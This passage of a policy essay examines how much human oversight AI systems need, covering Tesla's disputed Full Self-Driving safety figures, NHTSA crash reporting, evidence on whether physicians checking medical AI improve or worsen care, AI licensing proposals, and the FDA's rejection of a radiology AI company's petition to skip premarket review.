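One of those claims comes from Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, meaning it can steer and control speed but the driver must stay fully engaged. In 2026 a Tesla policy manager emailed Swedish regulators to ask for approval of FSD, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). He sent them slides with an estimate that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, close to the total number of US road deaths in 2015. EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) quotes researchers who object that the estimate assumes FSD would replace every vehicle in the US, including freight trucks. Even if the estimate were right, Swedish regulators could not use it to work out how many people would die because of a one-year delay,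 since few Swedish cars would have FSD in that year.

The slides also presented cars using FSD as traveling more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters consulted called Tesla's presentation misleading marketing rather than safety analysis, newmobility.news (2026) reported. Markey and Blumenthal's letter sets out four problems with Tesla's statistics:

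- Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compares them with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are milder. Federal figures for airbag crashes were available.
- It compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features.
- It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds. A driver who takes over to escape a dangerous maneuver may crash later than that.
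- It relies on data that cars transmit automatically, which can fail to arrive when a severe crash destroys the equipment.

For the last problem, the letter cites Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles. The first problem alone could matter a great deal. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that Reuters found Tesla's statistics overstated FSD's safety about threefold. An error of that size would shrink a sevenfold advantage to little more than twofold, before adjusting for the cars' age. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) notes that Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

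Bad statistics don't show that FSD is dangerous, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs. It also compares FSD cars in Europe with the newest Teslas without FSD, which avoids comparing new cars with old ones. RDW concluded that FSD makes roads safer when drivers use it correctly, and stressed that the car does not drive itself. After taking its own measurements, RDW thus accepted a weaker version of Tesla's claim, with the same condition about correct use that Musk had attached in 2016.

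Shortly before a European vote on FSD in September 2026, Tesla published its own European figures, claiming 4.1 times fewer crashes with the system on (Avto-magazin, *Tesla pred glasovanjem v Evropi potegnila asa iz rokava*, 2026). The American figures may be moving the other way. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reported that, among Teslas using driver assistance, crashes in which airbags deployed rose 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year before, a faster increase than in miles driven. Motorhead is a critical newsletter, and some of the overall rise probably comes from more city driving, which went from 36% to 42% of FSD miles.

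Tesla has also withheld details that would help outsiders judge its driving systems. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, and the Dutch approval file is also confidential. But secrecy doesn't prove that the results are bad. For about a year, Tesla was the only operator to redact every description of its driverless-car crashes. When it released all 17 descriptions in May 2026, Electrek found that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, though a few were worrying.

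### What developers want from crash reporting

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. It covers both fully automated cars and Level 2 systems such as FSD. The resulting federal records underlie Waymo's figures and let outsiders check its crash count. Waymo itself tells readers to trust the count partly because NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reports.

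NHTSA loosened the crash-reporting order in 2025 as part of a federal plan to remove barriers, speed up deployment and compete with China (Sedgwick, 2025). Companies got five days instead of one to report the worst crashes, and no longer had to report the most minor damage to driverless cars hit by other vehicles. Consumer Reports criticized the agency for scaling back the rules, especially for no longer requiring reports of some Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needs towing.

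The evidence supports some of this loosening. NHTSA says in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it often took several days to follow up on a report anyway, and that most companies contacted it right away about notable crashes. So the extra four days made little difference. Dropping towed Level 2 cars from the reporting requirement is harder to defend, because the agency lost information about a type of crash rather than getting it later.

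In 2026 NHTSA proposed to renew the order for three years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most major carmakers in the US, objected to continuing it in its current form. The group asked NHTSA to:

- stop requiring reports on Level 2 systems;
- shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds, as in European rules;
- exempt crashes with minor property damage.

It also offered to support a national database that barred states and cities from requiring their own reports. That would be preemption, in which national rules override state ones.

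The carmakers' group complained mostly about the burden of reporting and did not claim that reporting leads to deaths. NHTSA estimates that reporting takes the whole industry 19,208 hours and about $2.4 million a year. That is roughly 15 cents for each new vehicle sold in the US. The group thinks the estimate is much too low, because companies must look through thousands of crash notices to find the ones they have to report. But even at ten times the estimate, the cost would be about $1.50 per vehicle.

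Its other main complaint was that crash reports are of limited use without the number of miles driven. That is true, but it is a better argument for collecting mileage than for collecting fewer crash reports. Markey and Blumenthal, who share the complaint, want NHTSA to require mileage. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects rather than to rank companies. As a result, the public still has to rely on companies for the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

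NHTSA also turned down the carmakers' requests. It kept Level 2 reporting because those reports had informed numerous investigations. The group had suggested relying on existing defect reports and consumer complaints, but companies file the defect reports only every three months, and the reports don't identify which vehicles have automated systems. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the time a driver needs to take over and for confusion about who is in control. A five-second window would have brought the federal count closer to the one Tesla uses in its marketing. The group reasonably argued that such a broad requirement should go through formal rulemaking, which NHTSA plans to do.

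Even if all of Waymo's figures are right, they don't justify letting the company stop reporting crashes. The figures show that its cars did well with past software on certain streets. Developers update that software remotely, and a defect in the next version might first appear as a cluster of crash reports. Driverless taxis can stay on the road while being closely monitored, and the argument for keeping them there depends on data from that monitoring.

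Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, has asked NHTSA for a temporary exemption from federal vehicle safety standards. The argument against delay is fairly strong here, because regulators wrote many of the standards for cars with human drivers, and mirrors don't protect anyone in a car without a driver. That reasoning can justify an exemption without crash statistics, but it doesn't show that Zoox's vehicle drives safely or protects its passengers. Waymo's record doesn't show this either, because Waymo uses different vehicles and software. The Box Commons, a group that commented on the petition in April 2026, proposed independent assessment of vehicles like Zoox's.

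## Does a doctor checking the AI make care worse?

Emanuel and Baker-Butler think some medical AI will do best on its own. In the reply that Wachter published, they compare keeping a physician in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features when autonomous cars would kill fewer people. This argument can be tested for cars with crash records, but medicine has nothing comparable. They cite an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, but Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel conceding that "we don't know exactly how high" the rate is.

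### The argument and what it asks of regulators

The JAMA essay's argument runs as follows:

1. Generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it lose skill.
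3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. So a physician who stands by to correct the AI will probably make its results worse.
5. AI will probably be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030, so physicians and policymakers need to prepare now.

The conclusion about checking applies only to tasks at which AI alone is better, a limit Emanuel and colleagues accept. According to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. They also expect doctors to stay involved in surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures.

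The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary, described the essay as a call for regulators to "stop insisting on a human in the loop." The passage Axios quotes from the essay is vaguer. It calls on physicians, policymakers and others to "urgently devise approaches" to regulation, liability, payment, workflow and medical education, which could mean stricter rules or looser ones. Emanuel told Southwick that before autonomous AI can be widely used, someone has to settle who regulates it, who is liable for its mistakes and who pays for it.

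Still, The Medical Republic's reading is a natural inference. If a doctor's review makes care worse, a regulator who requires it harms patients.

### How AI performs without a doctor

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In one study, Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) and physicians interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios, and expert physicians rated both. In another, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 377 complex cases, and 20 internists diagnosed 302 of them.

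Microsoft tested the AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which worked within a budget of $8,000. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that, on a set of 56 difficult cases, the system found the solution about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. But the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access, so the comparison is unfair to them.

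| Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting complaints, favorable ratings (AMIE) | 97% | 50% |
| Reviewing symptoms across the body, favorable ratings (AMIE) | 88% | 35% |
| Taking a medication history, favorable ratings (AMIE) | 68% | 45% |
| Appropriate treatment (AMIE) | 90% | 37% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (o3) | 60% | 15.9% |

Differences this large would be hard to explain away. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that two newer systems, MIRA and AMIE, performed at least as well as physicians at managing patients. So there is good evidence that AI can beat doctors on tests like these, and the dispute is mostly about whether the tests resemble a clinic. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Southwick quotes, thinks they do not, and considers the claim that AI may outperform doctors "unproven."

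In a response on the website of the oncologist Vinay Prasad, one writer argues that in the studies where AI comes out ahead, a human expert had assembled and checked each case before the model saw it. Real medical records contain errors, so even a model that reasons perfectly can still reach a false conclusion. The writer describes one record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening, and cites a test on 2,400 real patients in which models did much worse once they had to gather the information themselves.

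Patients may also fail to tell the AI what it needs to know. Wachter cites a 2026 Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms. A participant might read about the worst headache of a patient's life and tell the AI about a "bad headache." Someone who actually had that headache would presumably describe it better. The objection is reasonable, but it also weakens the AMIE study, in which the patients were actors describing symptoms they didn't have.

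Emanuel and Baker-Butler have better evidence in a study of 461 visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a physician then saw the patient with access to the AI's recommendation. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. These were real patients, so the response on Prasad's site goes too far in claiming that an expert prepared the case in every study where AI did better.

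Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* identifies several limits in a study of this kind. The visits were to a virtual urgent care service, mostly for simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make any recommendation. Having an AI handle the high-confidence cases and pass the rest to a doctor may well be an excellent arrangement, but it still requires a doctor.

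### What a doctor adds and takes away

Even if AI outperforms doctors, a doctor who checks the AI doesn't necessarily make the results worse, because each can catch the other's mistakes. The main evidence that people and AI often fail to do this comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The paper combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper converted every difference into standard deviations.

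On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The result depended heavily on which one that was. The team did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate the pattern:

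| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has no good basis for overruling the AI.

These results support the essay, but Emanuel and colleagues are comparing doctors who use AI with AI working alone, not with doctors working alone. When the AI outperformed people, people working with it still did better than people working alone, by 0.74 standard deviations. A clinic that gives its doctors a good AI will therefore probably improve on the care it offers today, though letting the AI work alone might improve it more.

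Vaccaro and colleagues reject the conclusion that combining people with AI is a bad idea. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their results are therefore evidence against one common arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides. Human-in-the-loop rules usually require that arrangement.

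Few of these experiments involved generative AI, and only about 20 were in medicine. The same researchers have since addressed the first gap in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and read newer experiments and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. In an exploratory analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, but the main pattern held with almost entirely different studies and technology.

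The medical evidence is more mixed. In one study that epocrates describes, GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using it. Medical Economics presents a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies as reaching a similar conclusion to the 2024 meta-analysis, but the review found only that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone, which could mean they tied. If doctors neither help nor hurt, checking wastes their time but isn't dangerous.

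Emanuel explained the danger to Southwick by imagining an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor then has almost no errors to find and a great many chances to introduce one. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 AI decisions, fixes half of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones:

| Accuracy of the AI | Errors the doctor fixes | Right decisions the doctor spoils |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 16 |
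| 90% | 50 | 18 |
| 96% | 20 | 19 |
| 99% | 5 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 20 |

With these numbers, review stops being useful once the AI is right slightly more than 96% of the time. On the complex cases described above, o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first only 60% of the time. At that accuracy, the hypothetical doctor's review would help a great deal. The essay's conclusion holds only if the AI is much more accurate or the reviewer much worse.

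The table also counts all errors as equally serious. At 99% accuracy, review would still be worthwhile if the errors doctors fixed were more than about four times as harmful as the ones they introduced. That could easily be true of a doctor who occasionally stops a fatal dose but also orders some unnecessary blood tests. Most of the experiments on teams measured little besides average accuracy, which doesn't show how harmful the errors were.

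Psychologists have found reasons to expect doctors to review AI decisions badly, though. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's answer and ignore evidence against it. In the table, aversion would lead doctors to overrule more of the AI's correct decisions, and automation bias would lead them to fix fewer of its errors. The same doctor can show both, for instance by trusting the AI when busy and overruling it on a favorite diagnosis.

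Deskilling would make both numbers worse over time. Doctors who let AI make their diagnoses get less practice, and researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Emanuel and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect AI's advantage over doctors to grow. But removing doctors from routine diagnosis would give them even less practice, and Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power failure or cyberattack shuts down their computers. Hospitals would then have to find another way to keep their doctors competent.

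### Better notes and better health

Nearly all of these studies use process measures, which record how well someone carried out a step in the work, such as naming the correct diagnosis in a test case. An outcome is what happens to the patient. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points out that hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by measuring processes, and have learned that a better score often doesn't make patients healthier. Ranji's example is a randomized trial in Kenya.

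*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by a private company, Penda Health. Clinical officers with three-year diplomas provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit, and showed a green, yellow or red signal along with its advice. The officer could ignore the advice.

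A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and dying. This happened to 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

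The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but a modest one remains quite possible, so Ranji's statement that "the process improved, but the outcome did not" is a little too strong. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the tool could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and they estimate that detecting modest changes in rare events such as death would take more than 100,000 patients.

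An earlier report on a nearly identical tool made the benefit look larger. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda Health and OpenAI reported that 26.5% of diagnoses were probably incorrect without the tool and 23.2% with it. They calculated that using it for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would prevent 13,222 such errors. The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, or about 2,000 over the same number of visits, and the true figure could be zero. The two findings are consistent because many patients recover after a wrong diagnosis and others get worse after a correct one. But a health ministry that assumed every prevented error saved a patient would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

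Part of the Kenyan trial supports Emanuel, though critics of the essay cite the trial against it. The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal. It rated the tool's advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, yet the officers followed that advice fully in only 20%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians in real clinics were wrongly passing over good advice, as someone who believes in algorithm aversion would predict.

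The trial doesn't show whether patients would have done better with the AI alone, because none received that treatment. Emanuel told Southwick that few such studies exist partly because the rules on liability, regulation and payment obstruct them. That argument is partly right, since a regulator who demands real-world evidence before allowing autonomous care, but forbids the trials that could produce it, will never have to change the rule. This is a reason to allow supervised trials, but using the missing evidence as a reason to skip them would be circular.

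### Who gains from the answer

Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in his son Neal's clinic, Curai Health. Southwick reports that Neal Khosla said Curai was founded with "the mission of proving AI could outperform humans" at medicine's intellectual work. A company with that mission would find it awkward to publish the opposite conclusion. The Medical Republic reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. Its article mentions no comparable stake for Baker-Butler, Emanuel's research assistant.

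JAMA readers could find these interests in the authors' biographies and disclosures, but The Medical Republic complains that the journal did not explain how they might have shaped the article. Prasad complains instead that the disclosures list trivia, such as a fee Emanuel received for giving a talk at a university hospital, and that "disclosing everything means hiding what's relevant." Prasad also thinks critics are being selective, since most of JAMA's essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That doesn't make this essay more trustworthy, though it may be a good reason to distrust others too.

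The press release did more harm than the disclosures. According to The Medical Republic, JAMA called the essay a "peer-reviewed study" in its announcement on the news service EurekAlert, though it was an opinion piece with no new data. Forbes then reported on "new research", and Khosla's firm used the word "research" in its own write-up. Someone who reads that a study found doctors make AI worse will assume that somebody measured this in patients. The authors were more careful, and acknowledged in the essay that most of their evidence comes from simulations.

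They were arguably less careful about which evidence to count. An analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, but they dismissed it because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they cite a result in which GPT-4, also an old model, outperformed physicians. This is partly defensible, because if an old model beats doctors, a newer one probably will too, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about its successors. But anyone who discards unfavorable results on this basis still has to show that the newer models succeed at the tasks the old ones failed.

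On the other side, the AMA's members stand to gain from the rule that "physicians have to be in the loop," which the association's chief executive, John Whyte, defended to Axios. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA also called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA wants AI companies to carry liability insurance, and it would hold hospitals and insurers responsible if they require doctors to use a particular product.

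The AMA's case for shielding physicians from liability is hard to reconcile with its case for having them review the AI's recommendations. The AMA argues that an AI might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete test results or an outdated diagnosis, and that a physician may be unable to verify the inputs. That is a sensible reason not to blame the physician, but it is also a reason to doubt that the physician's review protects the patient.

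AI developers do not always gain from removing the doctor. Bettelheim and Owens describe an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A company in that position benefits from having a doctor check the software, even if the doctor catches no errors. A developer that sells fully autonomous care may therefore lose some legal protection, unless a new law replaces it.

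### Oversight without relying on each doctor

Some critics of keeping a human in the loop have no known investment in autonomous care. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate an AI's recommendations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. Price is not especially optimistic about the technology either. He cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia that worked at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognize features of that hospital's surroundings. Studies have found that clinicians often miss such flaws even with tools meant to reveal them.

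*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026, *BMJ Future Health*) describes the position this puts doctors in. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule and judges it harmless, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrules the AI and it was right, the patient's diagnosis is delayed and the doctor may face a lawsuit. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that the requirement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and is not a reliable safeguard. Doctors would benefit if regulators accepted this, because they would have less to answer for, but that interest is quite different from Curai's.

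Price and Emanuel agree that individual review is weak, and differ mainly in what they would do about it. For now, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, well-defined checking duties, with training and support. In the longer run, Price wants the FDA to require developers to test their products with minimal help from clinicians, as independent tools that could work where there are few experts. After a product goes on sale, specialists would audit random samples of its decisions. Busy doctors would no longer be the final check on the AI, but developers would have to meet a harder test before sale than they do now.

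Those audits cost money. Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) interviews a legal expert who says that rigorous monitoring is probably infeasible for many American hospitals. Price makes a similar point about small and underfunded hospitals. If regulators removed the doctor's review and left each hospital to arrange a substitute, many patients would have neither the review nor a substitute.

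Licensing is another option, which Emanuel proposed with Wachter and Bergman in May 2026, three months before the essay. In August the FDA issued a discussion paper that, according to Axios, considered evaluating generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated. This was a notable change for the agency. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, had talked about the need to "get out of the way," according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*. But the FDA regulates only software that counts as a medical device, so an FDA license would not cover all AI in healthcare.

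The details of a license matter more than the name. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) compares two recent proposals:

- The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill that would license companies to diagnose and prescribe with no human supervision of individual cases. A state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed the deadline, the company would get a two-year provisional license on the strength of its own sworn statement.
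- The AMA would authorize an AI system for one defined clinical function at a time. Its framework of October 2026 holds that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence."

The ethical argument in the Cicero bill is that oversight should protect public health and not "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions." But the bill also caps some damages for companies in its trial program and requires two-thirds of a governor's advisory board to approve new restrictions. A company could treat patients for two years before showing that it is as good as a prudent human provider. The evidence on human-AI teams doesn't support allowing this, because even if a doctor's review makes a good AI worse, a regulator still has to find out whether the AI is good. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, and neither passed.

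The AMA's framework is harder to dismiss as protectionism than its slogans are, because it sets conditions under which AI could take over clinical functions. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides such functions more finely, into five levels of autonomy. The important boundary is between an AI that prepares an order for someone to approve and an AI that carries out the order without approval for that case. Liu and Liu would require evidence from the particular setting before a task crossed that boundary, and would suspend the AI's authority if the conditions that made it safe no longer held.

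*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarizes an essay by the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They still want a human to answer for treatment decisions, which involve weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk on the patient's behalf. Better evidence of the AI's accuracy would not answer this objection, because it is about responsibility. But a doctor could take responsibility for a patient's treatment without approving every step the AI takes, much as a senior surgeon answers for a team.

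Utah is already trying autonomous care on a small scale by letting a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. For the same reason, a good record on renewals would be weak evidence that the chatbot could safely care for a new patient with chest pain.

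## Can monitoring after sale replace review before sale?

A company can accept that doctors will check its software's output and still object to a regulator reviewing the software before sale. Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for reading medical scans, raised this objection in October 2025, when it petitioned the FDA to let established companies sell certain new products without a review. It offered to monitor how the products performed once hospitals were using them. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026, and its point-by-point response shows in unusual detail how a regulator tested an ethical argument for less oversight.

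### The 510(k) process

US law puts medical devices into three classes according to how much control they need. The software in Harrison.ai's petition is in class II, the middle one. Before selling a class II device, a company usually has to send the FDA a premarket notification, called a 510(k), and wait until the FDA finds the device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (FDA, 2025).

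The review is therefore a comparison with an older product. A company whose software finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might show that its product does the same job as an earlier one, and does it about as well. It doesn't usually have to show that patients end up healthier.

Anyone may ask the FDA to exempt a type of class II device. The legal test is whether a 510(k) is necessary to assure the device's safety and effectiveness, and the FDA generally considers four questions:

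- Is the device free of any significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks?
- Do people already know well what makes such a device safe and effective?
- Would users readily notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or would the change add little risk?
- Would the device stay in the same class if its maker changed it?

If the FDA does not respond within 180 days, the petition succeeds by default. Aguilar (2026) reported in the STAT newsletter *An AI startup floats FDA deregulation, using an obscure backdoor* that the agency would normally almost certainly reply in detail, but that its leaders had made big promises about deregulation. Another concern was a conflict of interest, because news broke in February 2026 that Rick Abramson, a former senior executive at a Harrison.ai subsidiary, would lead the FDA office in charge of AI policy.

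### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, software that helps diagnose them, software that does both, and triage software, which alerts radiologists to urgent scans. A company with one clearance for triage software could sell more triage software without a 510(k). One clearance for any of the other three types would let the company sell more software of all three types without a 510(k).

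Harrison.ai argued that the current rules harmed patients. Its press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, said that delays and costs kept Americans from getting tools already available in Europe and Asia. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition called this an "innovation gap" and said that companies often sell a much reduced version of their product in the US. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, which Harrison.ai published after the refusal, described rural hospitals where patients may wait a long time for a radiologist to read a chest X-ray taken at night. It cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

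The company did not propose to remove every control. Existing rules on quality systems, complaints, adverse event reports and recalls would still apply, and companies using the exemption would have to:

- carry out a post-market plan that included monitoring the software's performance;
- let hospitals export the AI's results;
- put the instructions inside the software;
- sell only to sites that trained their staff, and whose main users could read the scans without the AI.

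Harrison.ai's own figures give a rough idea of what it stood to gain. It had 8 clearances covering 12 findings, while the kind of tool it says Americans lack evaluates more than 100 findings at once. At 1.5 findings per clearance, it would need almost 60 more clearances to offer 100 findings in the US. The true number could be much lower, because one application can cover several findings. In September 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported that a competitor had obtained a 510(k) clearance for software that detects lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities. Under the exemption, Harrison.ai would have needed no more clearances for products of the types it already had clearance for.

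Its competitors would have gained too. The company said the affected types made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices. That list has over 1,000 entries, so 15% is about 150 clearances. Each company's first device of these types would still have needed review.

The exemption would have saved companies testing costs as well as paperwork. The FDA commonly recommends reader studies, in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. The American College of Radiology pointed out that exempt companies could choose other tests, which would lower their costs and get products to market faster. It expected companies such as Harrison.ai, whose software looks for many findings, to benefit most.

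### Who supported it and who objected

The petition drew more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. Two other companies that sell radiology AI, Lunit and Quibim, supported it, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Lunit argued that repeating the 510(k) process added little safety when the manufacturer was experienced, and that the exemption would still prevent "indiscriminate market entry of unproven manufacturers." New companies would have had to go through a review that their established rivals could skip, so Lunit had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to favor this limit.

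Another vendor, RevealDx, asked the FDA to reject the whole petition because nobody had established how well monitoring works for such products. RevealDx had just obtained a clearance and might have qualified for the exemption itself, which makes its objection more persuasive than most. But it had also recently paid for a review and may have wanted its rivals to pay for theirs.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption but recognized "legitimate challenges" in the petition. It agreed that rules written for unchanging devices fit AI badly, and that preventing a company from updating its software can put patients at risk. It mainly objected to treating one product's clearance as evidence about the next product. Software that works on mammograms may fail on lung scans, where the images, patients and risk factors are different. RSNA also warned that AI failures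 in radiology can go unnoticed, since a missed finding doesn't look like a malfunction.

The American College of Radiology (2026) took no position on the petition but made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted a modified version. It wanted to stop companies from using clearance of an easy product to qualify harder ones for the exemption, so clearance for flat chest X-rays would not cover three-dimensional chest CT scans. It also asked for public summaries of each exempt device, random audits of companies' monitoring, and regular reviews of whether to keep the exemption. It recommended that exempt companies be allowed to sell only to hospitals that sent performance data to an independent national registry.

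The college runs a registry of this kind, Assess-AI, and named it as an example. The college's members also had financial concerns about doing extra monitoring without extra pay, losing access to some billing codes, and liability. The concern about unpaid monitoring is also evidence against the petition, which depended on monitoring that many small hospitals may be unable to afford.

The government's own monitoring was also weak. A 2024 Government Accountability Office report, quoted in STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026), found that the FDA itself considered its methods for monitoring products on the market "inadequate." The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) gave an example of how slowly problems can emerge after sale. Hospitals widely adopted an older generation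 of software for reading mammograms before there was good evidence that it helped patients. Researchers later found that it led to more false positives and more women being called back, without a clear reduction in deaths.

But the same comment weakens the case for the current review. It cites a 2025 analysis that found many FDA-cleared AI devices lacked robust testing outside the setting where their makers developed them.

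### The FDA's answers

Harrison.ai's central claim was that a company with one clearance has shown it can develop similar products safely. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA replied with evidence from its own files. It looked at every application it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had first put all of them on hold, in each case partly because of deficient test methods or results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software.

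According to FDA's *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions* (2022), the letter that puts an application on hold generally raises at least one major issue, while reviewers generally handle minor problems by phone or email.

Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if even experienced companies fail every time, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. The company slightly misreports the figure, writing that deficient testing was a reason "in most cases" rather than in all, but its argument doesn't depend on this. A hold rate of 100% shows that experience didn't prevent holds, but it isn't evidence that the holds protected anyone.

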